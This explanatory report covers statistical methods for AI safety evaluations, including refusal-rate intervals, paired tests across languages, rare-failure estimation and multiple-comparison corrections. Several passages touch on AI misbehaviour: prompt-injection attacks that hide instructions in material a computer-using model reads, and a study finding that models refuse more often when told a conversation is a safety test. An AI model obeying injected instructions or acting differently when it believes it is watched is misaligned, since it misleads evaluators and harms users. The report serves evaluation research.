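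With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage, meaning how often its intervals contained the true rate, also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 resamples. Both methods did worse on smaller datasets, and both gave wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals had close to the stated coverage at every dataset size. Clopper-Pearson intervals had more than the stated coverage because they were wider than necessary.

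Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, for example with thousands of questions. But they argue that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, because the number varies by case. The better methods are just as easy to run and do no worse on large datasets, so an evaluator loses nothing by always using them.

The argument is stronger for safety evaluations than the 92.5% suggests. The simulation weighted all true rates equally, so only a tenth of the simulated models had refusal rates above 90%, where a well-trained model's rate usually lies. In that range the textbook interval can do much worse, as the figures of 88% and 63% above show.

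Of the other three intervals, Wilson is a sensible default for a table of 41 conditions, and Clopper-Pearson is safer when a release decision depends on a single limit. Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals have about the right coverage on average, but not for every true rate. With 100 prompts, both contain a true refusal rate of 95% about 97% of the time, but a true rate of 99% only about 92% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain each of these rates about 98% of the time, and contain any true rate at least 95% of the time.

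The Beta interval also depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that only the data determine the result. They warn that a more specific prior can give narrower intervals but may be arbitrary or wrong. With 100 prompts, the prior usually matters little. For example, if the model refuses all 100, the lower limit is 96.4% with a uniform prior and 96.9% with a prior equivalent to 20 earlier prompts with a 95% refusal rate.

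### When there are no failures

A condition with no observed failures still has an upper limit on its failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability that the model refuses all $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The limit is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Zero failures in 100 prompts is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3%. Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% comes from the same equation.

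*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to repeated responses to one prompt. If none of the $n$ responses is harmful, the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is 5% for a 95% interval. With 100 responses this is 3.6%, slightly more than the 3% from the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

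The rule of three is for a single condition. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% in all 40 shifted conditions of the invented evaluation. Each condition has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures in 100 prompts, so on average about two of the 40 will. An evaluator who picks out those two and reports that their failure rates are probably below 3% is wrong, because they showed no failures by chance.

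To be 95% confident that all 40 limits hold at once, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 40, as in Bonferroni's rule:

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{40}\right)^{1/n} \approx \frac{6.7}{n}$$

With 100 prompts, the limit for each condition with no failures is then about 6.5%. This is higher than the baseline's observed 5% failure rate, so finding no failures in one of the 40 conditions does not show that the model is as safe there as in English. The limit is valid whether or not the conditions are independent.

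If all 40 conditions had no failures, applying the rule of three to the pooled 4,000 responses would give a much lower limit, 0.075%, but only on the average failure rate. One condition could be far worse than the average. The rule also requires the responses to be independent, but the evaluation has 40 versions of the same 100 requests.

### What a threshold of 0.1% requires

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no failures. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,740 prompts in total. To show this for 40 conditions at once, the evaluator needs about 6,700 failure-free prompts in each condition.

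A test like this will also reject many models that meet the threshold. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would answer 2,995 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. The evaluator can reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting such a model by using more prompts and allowing a few failures.

A public benchmark uses this threshold. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The test grades chat models from "Poor" to "Excellent". The four lower grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system, but "Excellent" requires that no more than 0.1% of responses violate the benchmark's standard. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crimes or privacy. Each model gets one overall grade and one for each hazard.

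The grade depends on the observed share of violations, with no allowance for chance. A model with 12 violations in 12,000 responses has an overall observed rate of 0.1%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.17%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer violations.

For a single hazard, 1,000 prompts are too few to show that a model meets the 0.1% threshold. Even with no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. A model whose true violation rate is 0.2%, twice the threshold, would have no violations about 14% of the time and at most one about 41% of the time. It is unclear whether one violation, a rate of exactly 0.1%, is acceptable. The grading table in *AILuminate* sets the limit at "at most 0.1%", while MLCommons' results page for one model, *Claude 3.5 Haiku 20241022 (API)*, gives the limit as less than 0.1%.

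So far this has mattered little in practice. *AILuminate* says that the models tested at the time fell well short of the top grade, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions several frontier models graded "Very Good" or "Good". *AILuminate* also says that errors by its automated judge are a larger source of uncertainty than chance. At this threshold, these errors alone could decide the grade, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would use up the whole allowance.

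### Two successes against five

Rare failures also make it hard to rank models. Anthropic tested how well its models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. As each model operated a computer through its screen, an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts against it, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. Two attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against Claude Opus 5 (0.18%).

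Anthropic calls the difference between the two rates "not distinguishable from noise at these low absolute rates", although one is two and a half times the other. A short calculation confirms this. Both models faced the same number of attempts, so if they were equally robust, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to come against either model. A split at least as uneven as two to five would then occur 45% of the time. Even a split of one to six would give a p-value of 0.125, and only zero to seven would be significant. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.01% to 0.26% for Fable 5.1 and 0.06% to 0.42% for Opus 5.

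Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 2,800 attempts in 14 scenarios as independent. All five successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario, so they may reflect a single weakness that the attacker exploited repeatedly. The two successes against Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore looks more robust than Opus 5 if we count successful attempts, but less robust if we count scenarios with at least one success. One of the two successes counted against Fable 5.1 was actually against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter blocks a request.

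The small number of scenarios makes larger differences uncertain too. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as more robust than Claude Fable 5, against which 2.5% of attempts succeeded. It clearly was in these 14 scenarios. But attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in six scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in two, and an exact McNemar test on those counts cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however the scenarios overlap. The test ignores how often attacks succeeded within each scenario, which clustered standard errors would take into account. Still, 14 scenarios are weak evidence about how the two models would compare in others.

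### Estimating rates too low to count

If a model fails once in 100,000 responses, an evaluator needs about a million responses to see ten failures. Even ten failures give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about a third of the rate. Several recent methods try to estimate such rates from far fewer responses. Most make failures more common in a controlled way and then correct for the change. For example, if an altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this reweighting importance sampling.

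These methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts because of the randomness in its responses. They do not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so they cannot replace testing more prompts.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, before and after safety training. The training changed the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). ALE reverses this change and exaggerates it:

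$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_{\text{before}}(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_{\text{before}}(u) - \log p_{\text{after}}(u)\right] - \log Z$$

Here $u$ is a possible next token and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safety-trained model, setting it to 0 gives the model before safety training, and positive values make the failures that the training suppressed even more common than they were before it.

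The next step is to choose a value of $\alpha$. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to rise roughly linearly with $\alpha$ until failures become so common that the line bends. ALE estimates where the linear range ends by measuring how far the model's responses move away from those of the model before training, which doesn't require labeling any responses.

The evaluator then labels one batch of 1,024 responses at the chosen value $\alpha^*$. In the main example, $\alpha^*$ is 4.5 and 124 of the responses are failures. The token probabilities of those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, which gives the slope $\hat s$ of the line. The estimated failure rate at any other value $\beta$ is

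$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$$

and setting $\beta$ to −1 gives the estimate for the safety-trained model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 of these estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of responses. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the direct count and another was five times too high. ALE assumes that the line stays straight from $\alpha^*$ back to the target, where there may be no failures to check it against. Importance sampling on the same batch avoids this assumption but fails when the altered model doesn't produce the same kinds of failure as the original. In one case, its estimate was about 1% of the direct count, while ALE's was 31% too high.

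The evidence so far comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code that could contain security flaws. It doesn't include refusals of harmful requests or prompts in other languages. The method needs the full token probabilities of both versions of the model. Usually only the developer has these, unless the model's weights are public.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur without changing the model. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then continues more responses from the groups that seem more likely to fail and fewer from the rest, and adjusts the weight of each response to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are formed, but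 poor grouping makes it noisier.

The method was tested on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000 for a particular opening. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000 over 40 runs. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. Plain sampling would have needed only about twice as many samples for the same precision. The method did worse than plain sampling when the groups were random or depended only on how toxic the unfinished text already was. Unlike importance sampling, it lets the evaluator reuse the same responses if the definition of a failure changes.

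Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful response. Their algorithm searches for possible harmful responses and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The search may miss some, so the total can be too low, but it can't exceed the true probability as long as the judge labels the responses correctly. In contrast, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit stays at zero until a harmful response appears in the sample.

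## Comparing a condition with the baseline on the same prompts

In the invented evaluation, the model refuses 95 of the 100 requests in English and 89 in Swahili. To judge whether the 6-point gap could be due to chance, the evaluator needs an interval or a test for the gap itself, rather than separate intervals for the two rates. Because both conditions use the same requests, the evaluator can compare the model's two responses to each request.

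### What pairing removes

Some harmful requests are blatant and others are borderline. If English and Swahili had separate prompts, one language might get more borderline requests by chance, and its refusal rate would be lower even if the model treated both languages alike. With shared prompts, extra borderline requests lower both rates, and most of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

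Miller shows how much this reduces the variance of the gap:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a prompt's long-run refusal probabilities in the two conditions, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The covariance is large when the model tends to answer the same prompts in both conditions. In Miller's example, the scores in each condition are spread evenly from 0 to 1, have a correlation of 0.5 across conditions, and contain no response sampling noise. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third. Bowyer and colleagues note that a negative correlation might increase the variance, but translations of the same request are unlikely to be negatively correlated.

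Pairing does not remove the random variation in each response, because the model generates the two responses separately. It also does not remove problems specific to one request in one language, such as a bad translation. When the model refuses every baseline prompt, pairing does not reduce the standard error, because the baseline has no variation to cancel. In *SomaliBench Eval*, for example, Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 English prompts and 60 of the Somali ones, and the standard error of that 40-point gap is 4.9 points with or without pairing.

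### An exact McNemar test by hand

A two-by-two table sorts the 100 requests by what the model did in each language. Suppose the invented evaluation gives these counts:

| | Refused in Swahili | Not refused in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 87 | 8 | 95 |
| Not refused in English | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The model refused 87 requests in both languages and three in neither, so these 90 requests contribute equally to both refusal rates. The gap between the rates comes entirely from the ten discordant pairs, which are the eight requests refused only in English and the two refused only in Swahili. The other 90 requests affect only the size of the gap, because they count toward the total. The same ten discordant pairs would produce a gap of 6 points in 100 requests but 0.6 points in 1,000.

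If there were no true gap, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often ten tosses would give a split at least as uneven as eight to two. The probability of two or fewer heads is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}}{2^{10}} = \frac{1+10+45}{1024} = 0.055$$

Doubling this to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of 0.109. The result is not significant, even before correcting for the other 39 comparisons.

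The unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.12, so pairing made little difference here. Pairing can matter much more, because the same two refusal rates can come from different tables of paired outcomes. Each row below has 95 refusals in English and 89 in Swahili. The last two columns use methods explained later.

| Refused only in English | Refused only in Swahili | Exact p-value | Mid-p value | Bonett-Price interval for the gap (points) |
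|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.6 to 11.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 | −0.1 to 11.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 | −0.7 to 12.4 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.210 | 0.143 | −2.2 to 14.0 |

The first row has the fewest discordant pairs that these refusal rates allow, and the last row has the most. A reader who knows only the two rates therefore can't tell whether the paired result is significant.

The exact test never produces more than 5% false positives when there is no gap, but it usually produces far fewer, which reduces its power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact test's false positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For a split of eight against two, this gives 0.109 − 0.044 = 0.065. The mid-p version's false positive rate isn't guaranteed to stay within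 5%, but it was below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios examined.

The choice between the exact and mid-p versions can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. One of the paper's medical examples has the same seven-to-one split as the second row of the table: of 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, seven had overreactive airways only after it and one only before. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. An evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the mid-p version, after simulating many methods on evaluations with 15 to 100 items.

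### An interval for the paired gap

If $b$ is the number of prompts refused only in the baseline and $c$ the number refused only in the other condition, the textbook standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With counts of eight and two, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 3.8 points when the evaluator ignores the pairing. The paired interval runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points and the unpaired one from −1.5 to 13.5, so pairing makes the interval about a fifth narrower.

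With small samples, the textbook paired interval has the same weakness as the one for a single rate: it is too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both this interval and the bootstrap contained the true gap too rarely on small datasets. They recommend a Bayesian model of the paired outcomes. Arawjo found that a simpler method, published by Bonett and Price in 2012, had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. It adds one to each discordant count and two to the number of prompts:

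$$\tilde b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde c = \frac{c+1}{n+2}, \qquad (\tilde b - \tilde c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - (\tilde b - \tilde c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For the main example, this gives −0.7 to 12.4 points, so the Swahili failure rate could be slightly below the English rate or more than three times as high.

Arawjo also found that no bootstrap interval for paired pass-or-fail data reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. *SomaliBench Eval* used a paired bootstrap on 100 prompts, but its gaps are so large that the choice of interval hardly matters. For Gemma-2-9B, the bootstrap interval is 31 to 50 points and the Bonett-Price interval is 29 to 49. All 40 discordant pairs went the same way, which gives an exact p-value of about two in a trillion.

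### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Many readers compare two conditions by checking whether their error bars overlap. Arawjo lists this among the common practices that do not show whether the conditions differ. The check is too strict even when the two conditions have separate prompts. If both rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors (1.96 for each interval). In an unpaired test, the difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap exceeds 2.77, because the standard error of a difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of each rate. When the intervals just touch, the test's p-value is about 0.006.

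*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two confidence intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap even though the test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.03. For separate samples, the p-value is below 0.05 if the intervals don't overlap, and above 0.05 if one interval contains the estimate from the other sample.

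The second shortcut is unreliable for paired data. The Wilson interval for the English refusal rate runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, so it contains the Swahili estimate of 89%. But if the model refused six requests only in English and none only in Swahili, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.031. Both intervals are the same for every row of the table of possible splits, because neither uses information about which requests the model refused in both languages.

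A chart of the 40 gaps, each with its own paired interval, therefore shows directly how each condition differs from the baseline, while a chart of the 41 refusal rates with error bars can lead readers to make the wrong comparison.

### Pooling languages

An evaluator may also want to know whether the model refuses less often outside English on average. The 30 languages provide 3,000 responses, but these come from only 100 requests. If the model answers the same fraud request in 20 languages, those failures are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

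A clustered standard error allows for this. The evaluator treats all versions of one request as a cluster and adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them. The ordinary standard error squares each deviation separately. In a compact form, Miller's formula for an average score is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

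where $n$ is the number of responses, $s_{i,c}$ is the score of response $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The sum within a cluster is large when responses to the same request tend to fall on the same side of the average, and small when their deviations cancel. If every request got the same label in all 30 languages, the 3,000 responses would count as 100. If labels were unrelated across languages, they would count as 3,000.

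Real data usually fall in between. Miller calculated both standard errors for MGSM, a test with 250 school maths problems, each written in ten languages. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62, 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 answers were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. Refusals may be more or less similar across languages than maths answers are, so the ratio for a safety evaluation has to come from its own data.

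The evaluator applies the same idea to the pooled gap between English and the other languages. When every request appears in every language, the evaluator takes each request and subtracts the average of its 30 non-English labels from its English label. The standard error of the pooled gap is the standard deviation of these 100 differences divided by 10, the square root of the number of requests.

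Suppose the refusal rate is 95% in English and averages 91% in the 30 languages. Treating the 3,000 differences as independent might give a standard error of 0.5 points and an interval from 3.0 to 5.0 points. If the 100 average differences, one per request, have a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the correct standard error is about 1.6 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1. Differences for the same request are similar partly because all 30 comparisons use the same English response, so one unlucky English response affects all of them.

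Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used both kinds of analysis. They tested four models in English and five Indian languages to see whether the models refuse more often when a note tells them that the conversation is a safety test. The 47,880 responses come from only 399 prompts. They used McNemar's test to compare two versions of the note within one model and one language. For questions that combined languages or models, they used generalised estimating equations (GEE), a regression method that groups all the responses to a prompt. Telling the models about the test raised refusals of harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 points on average, and the increase was significant in 23.

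### When there are few clusters

According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and resampling whole clusters has the same problem. The CR2 correction and the wild cluster bootstrap help but still depend on the clusters in the sample. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

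With 100 requests as clusters, the problem should be modest. It is more serious if the requests form groups. *SomaliBench Eval*, for example, draws its 100 prompts from seven harm categories. If a model is especially weak on privacy requests, its results on the ten prompts in that category are related too, and seven categories are too few to estimate how much results vary between categories.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the grouping of questions can matter. It compares each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with the next one in the ranking. If the questions are treated as independent, the exam is too small to separate four of the nine pairs. If the 14 subjects are treated as clusters, it is too small to separate six. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, clustering by subject raises the number of questions needed from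 432 to 13,621, which is more than the exam contains. Grouping questions by difficulty instead leaves all nine pairs unresolved, and grouping them at random leaves four. The estimates of similarity within a subject are uncertain because there are only 14 subjects.

### New prompts or new languages

When every prompt is run in every language, responses can be correlated both within a prompt and within a language. Statisticians call this crossed dependence. A standard error clustered by prompt accounts only for the correlation within prompts. Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

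The difference between English and language $\ell$ on request $i$ has four parts:

$$D_{i\ell} = \mu + a_i + b_\ell + e_{i\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap, $a_i$ is the effect of the request, $b_\ell$ is the effect of the language, and $e_{i\ell}$ is everything else, including the luck of the response. With 100 requests and 30 languages, the variance of the pooled gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{100} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{30} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{3000}$$

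if both the requests and the languages are random draws. If the claim is only about these 30 languages, the middle term disappears, because another study of the same languages would have the same language effects.

The same distinction applies to resampling. To resample by prompt, the evaluator draws 100 requests with replacement, keeps each request's responses in English and the 30 other languages, and recalculates the pooled gap. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. To resample by language, the evaluator draws 30 languages with replacement and keeps all 100 requests in each. To resample by both, the evaluator draws requests and languages separately and uses the responses to each drawn request in each drawn language.

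The table continues the example with a pooled gap of 4 points. Its intervals come from the formula, with assumed standard deviations of 15 points for the request effects, 5 for the language effects and 23 for the rest.

| What the evaluator resamples | What the result applies to | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | New prompts in these 30 languages | 1.6 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
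| Languages | These 100 prompts in new languages | 1.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Both | New prompts in new languages | 1.8 | 0.5 to 7.5 |

Resampling both gives a standard error of about 1.9 points here, slightly larger than the formula gives, because it counts the leftover variation about three times.

Language effects matter much more if one language is very different. Suppose the gap is 1 point in 29 languages and 91 points in the other. The average is still 4 points, but the standard error from the variation between languages alone is 3 points. About 36% of resamples by language leave out the language with the 91-point gap, and others include it two or three times. The resulting interval is wide, which is appropriate for a claim about new languages because one collapse is little basis for predicting how many others will collapse. Among these 30 languages, only one collapsed, and the average doesn't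 show that.

Claims about new languages are also harder to support because evaluators rarely choose languages at random. They choose widely spoken ones, or ones for which they can find annotators. Resampling 30 such languages cannot show how the model behaves in languages that nobody would have considered testing.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, settle these questions before collecting data. Their study protocol covers the efficiency and accuracy of reasoning in different languages, not safety, but it has a similar grid of conditions. It starts from 240 problems in English and seven other languages, with three models and 47,520 planned runs. They chose the languages deliberately, so they treat them as fixed and limit their conclusions to those eight. The English baseline runs once for each problem, model and budget,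 and all seven comparisons share it. When they resample a problem, they keep all its conditions together, which preserves the correlation between comparisons that the shared baseline creates.

The protocol also resamples blocks of runs that share the machine's thermal state, since a hot computer could affect the time and energy measurements of every run in a block. A safety evaluation could do the same for responses collected on the same day or from the same version of the model's software. Zhu and Wang cite earlier work on online experiments showing that intervals can be too narrow when an analysis ignores one of several sources of dependence.

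### Common errors in published comparisons

Counting repeated responses to a prompt as separate prompts makes a confidence interval too narrow. If an evaluator collects ten responses to each of 100 prompts and finds a 95% refusal rate, the textbook formula with 1,000 responses gives a standard error of 0.7 points. But if all ten responses to each prompt get the same label, the correct standard error is 2.2 points. A reader can spot this error when the sample size used for an interval is larger than the number of distinct prompts. When comparing a condition with the baseline, the evaluator should average the responses to each prompt under each of the two, take the difference for each prompt, and calculate the standard error from those differences.

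Prompts in a safety evaluation may not be independent, because several may be variants of one request. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, has a similar structure, with 250 factual statements made up of one accurate and one inaccurate statement for each of 125 questions. An earlier version of its analysis inferred the clusters from the items' names and so treated all 250 statements as independent, although another field in the dataset recorded the question each came from. Correcting the error changed no conclusion, but a reader could have found it only by checking the data.

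Unpaired tests on paired data are easier to spot, because the report names a chi-square test, Fisher's exact test or a two-proportion test and gives total refusals without the number of discordant pairs. Such a test usually misses more real differences than a paired one. *SomaliBench Eval* avoids the problem by printing both discordant counts beside each p-value, so anyone can repeat the test.

Dropping different prompts from different conditions is worse, because it can change the gap itself. The usual sign is unequal sample sizes, such as 100 responses in English and 91 in Swahili. Depending on the nine missing responses, the Swahili refusal rate over all 100 prompts could fall anywhere in a 9-point range, which is wider than the 6-point gap.

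The same error can arise when a rate covers only some of the responses. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests with a link to a web page, which the models could decline to open. When four closed-weight models opened the page, they gave harmful answers at an average rate of 46.5% in English and 44.9% in Haitian Creole. These rates cover different sets of requests, because the models opened the page for 39% of the English requests and 79% of the Haitian Creole ones. Among requests for which a model opened the page in both languages, harmful answers were at least 19 percentage points more common in Haitian Creole. The requests for which a model opened the page only in Haitian Creole led to harmful answers less often, which lowered that language's average and hid the difference.

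Matching in this way makes the comparison fair, but it limits the result to requests that pass the first stage in both languages. Nawal and colleagues also report the share of all scorable requests in which the model opens the page and then gives a harmful answer, so requests that stop earlier still count in the total. Zhu and Wang similarly keep timeouts, malformed answers and rejected inputs in the analysis as failures. They replace a run only if it fails before the model receives the request and for a reason unrelated to that request.

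## Correcting for many comparisons

The hypothetical evaluation gives 40 p-values, one for each shifted condition. If the model is equally safe in every condition, about two of these p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. To say which gaps are real, the evaluator has to decide which tests to count and then correct for their number.

### Choosing the family

A family is the set of comparisons over which the evaluator controls an error rate. One grid can supply several families. Comparing each of 40 conditions with plain English takes 40 comparisons, and comparing all 41 conditions with each other takes 820. Comparing the 40 conditions with English separately for each combination of four models and seven harm categories takes 1,120. Dividing a 5% significance level by these numbers gives thresholds of 0.00125, 0.00006 and 0.00004.

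The family should contain the comparisons the evaluator intends to base claims on. Extra comparisons make every test harder to pass, and some of the extra tests may have no chance of passing. For example, 100 prompts in seven categories leave about 14 per category. The exact McNemar test on 14 prompts can't give a p-value below 0.00012, so no single category could reach the threshold of 0.00004. With samples this small, it makes more sense to describe the category results without testing them.

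The evaluator should choose the family before seeing the results. If the Base64 gap has a p-value of 0.0030, it fails in a family of 40 but passes in a family of the five encodings, where the threshold is 0.01. Either family is defensible if chosen in advance, although separate families for languages, encodings and framings allow up to a 15% chance of at least one false positive across the three. After seeing the results, an evaluator can often find a family in which a favoured gap passes. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) describes how biologists can split their tests into many small families, or leave out non-significant comparisons so that the rest need less correction.

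A simple safeguard is to correct for every comparison made, including those that the write-up leaves out. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) reports seven comparisons with a base model but corrects for all 28 pairs of systems, so the number of comparisons corrected for doesn't depend on which systems score highest. Chandrahas does the same with a published ranking of nine models on the MMLU exam. Only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are of interest, but a ranking implicitly compares all 36 pairs. After correction for 36 tests, three of the eight gaps are not significant.

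### Three procedures on one list

Suppose the five smallest of the 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.00127, 0.0030, 0.0048 and 0.0120, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the evaluator would report five gaps.

Bonferroni's procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among $m$ tests, by comparing every p-value with $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. With 40 tests and a significance level of 5%, each test has at most a 0.125% chance of a false positive, and these chances add up to at most 5%.

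Holm's procedure controls the same error rate but is less strict after the first step. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th one with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}$$

In Holm's procedure, the evaluator stops at the first p-value that fails its threshold and declares only the earlier ones significant. The threshold can rise because each gap declared real leaves one fewer test that could produce a false positive. Holm's procedure finds every gap that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, so the main reason to use Bonferroni's is its simplicity.

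The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the comparisons declared significant. The evaluator finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most

$$\frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and declares the $k$ smallest significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
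| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.00127 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |

Bonferroni's procedure finds one gap, Holm's finds two, and Benjamini-Hochberg finds four.

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, whether one condition is significant depends heavily on the p-values of the others. If ten more of the conditions had p-values near zero, the p-value of 0.0120 would rank fifteenth, where the threshold is 0.01875, and it would pass. A few collapsed languages therefore make a borderline one more likely to pass.

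Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader compares with 0.05. For Bonferroni, the software multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, as *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* shows for a list of ten genes. With 40 tests, Holm's version multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next by 39 and so on, and raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Several comparisons can therefore share one adjusted value. In Chandrahas's ranking, all three non-significant gaps have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

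### A screen and a published claim

The right error rate depends on what happens after a false positive. In a screen, the evaluator will test the flagged languages again on new prompts, so a false positive only means some extra translation work. The false discovery rate suits this purpose. Controlling it at 5% keeps the average share of false positives among flagged conditions to at most one in 20 over many repeated evaluations. The share among the four conditions flagged this time could be higher.

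The family-wise error rate is more suitable for a published claim that a model is less safe in a particular language. Such a claim may never be tested again, yet other people will cite it and the developer may retrain the model because of it. With that criterion, the list supports claims about only two conditions.

Lazic warns that researchers who find nothing with family-wise control can switch to the false discovery rate afterwards, which is the same problem as choosing the family late. Lazic also revives a check that Steinfatt proposed in 1979, dividing the expected number of false positives by the number of significant results. If an evaluator runs 40 tests at the 5% level, expects two false positives and finds five significant gaps, up to about 40% of those gaps could be due to chance.

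### When every gap shares one baseline

All 40 gaps use the same English responses, so if the English sample scores unusually well by chance, that inflates every gap. The shared baseline gives any two gaps a correlation of 0.5 when each condition has its own prompts and all conditions have the same sample size and refusal rate. With shared prompts, the correlation is also 0.5 if refusals are equally correlated between every pair of conditions.

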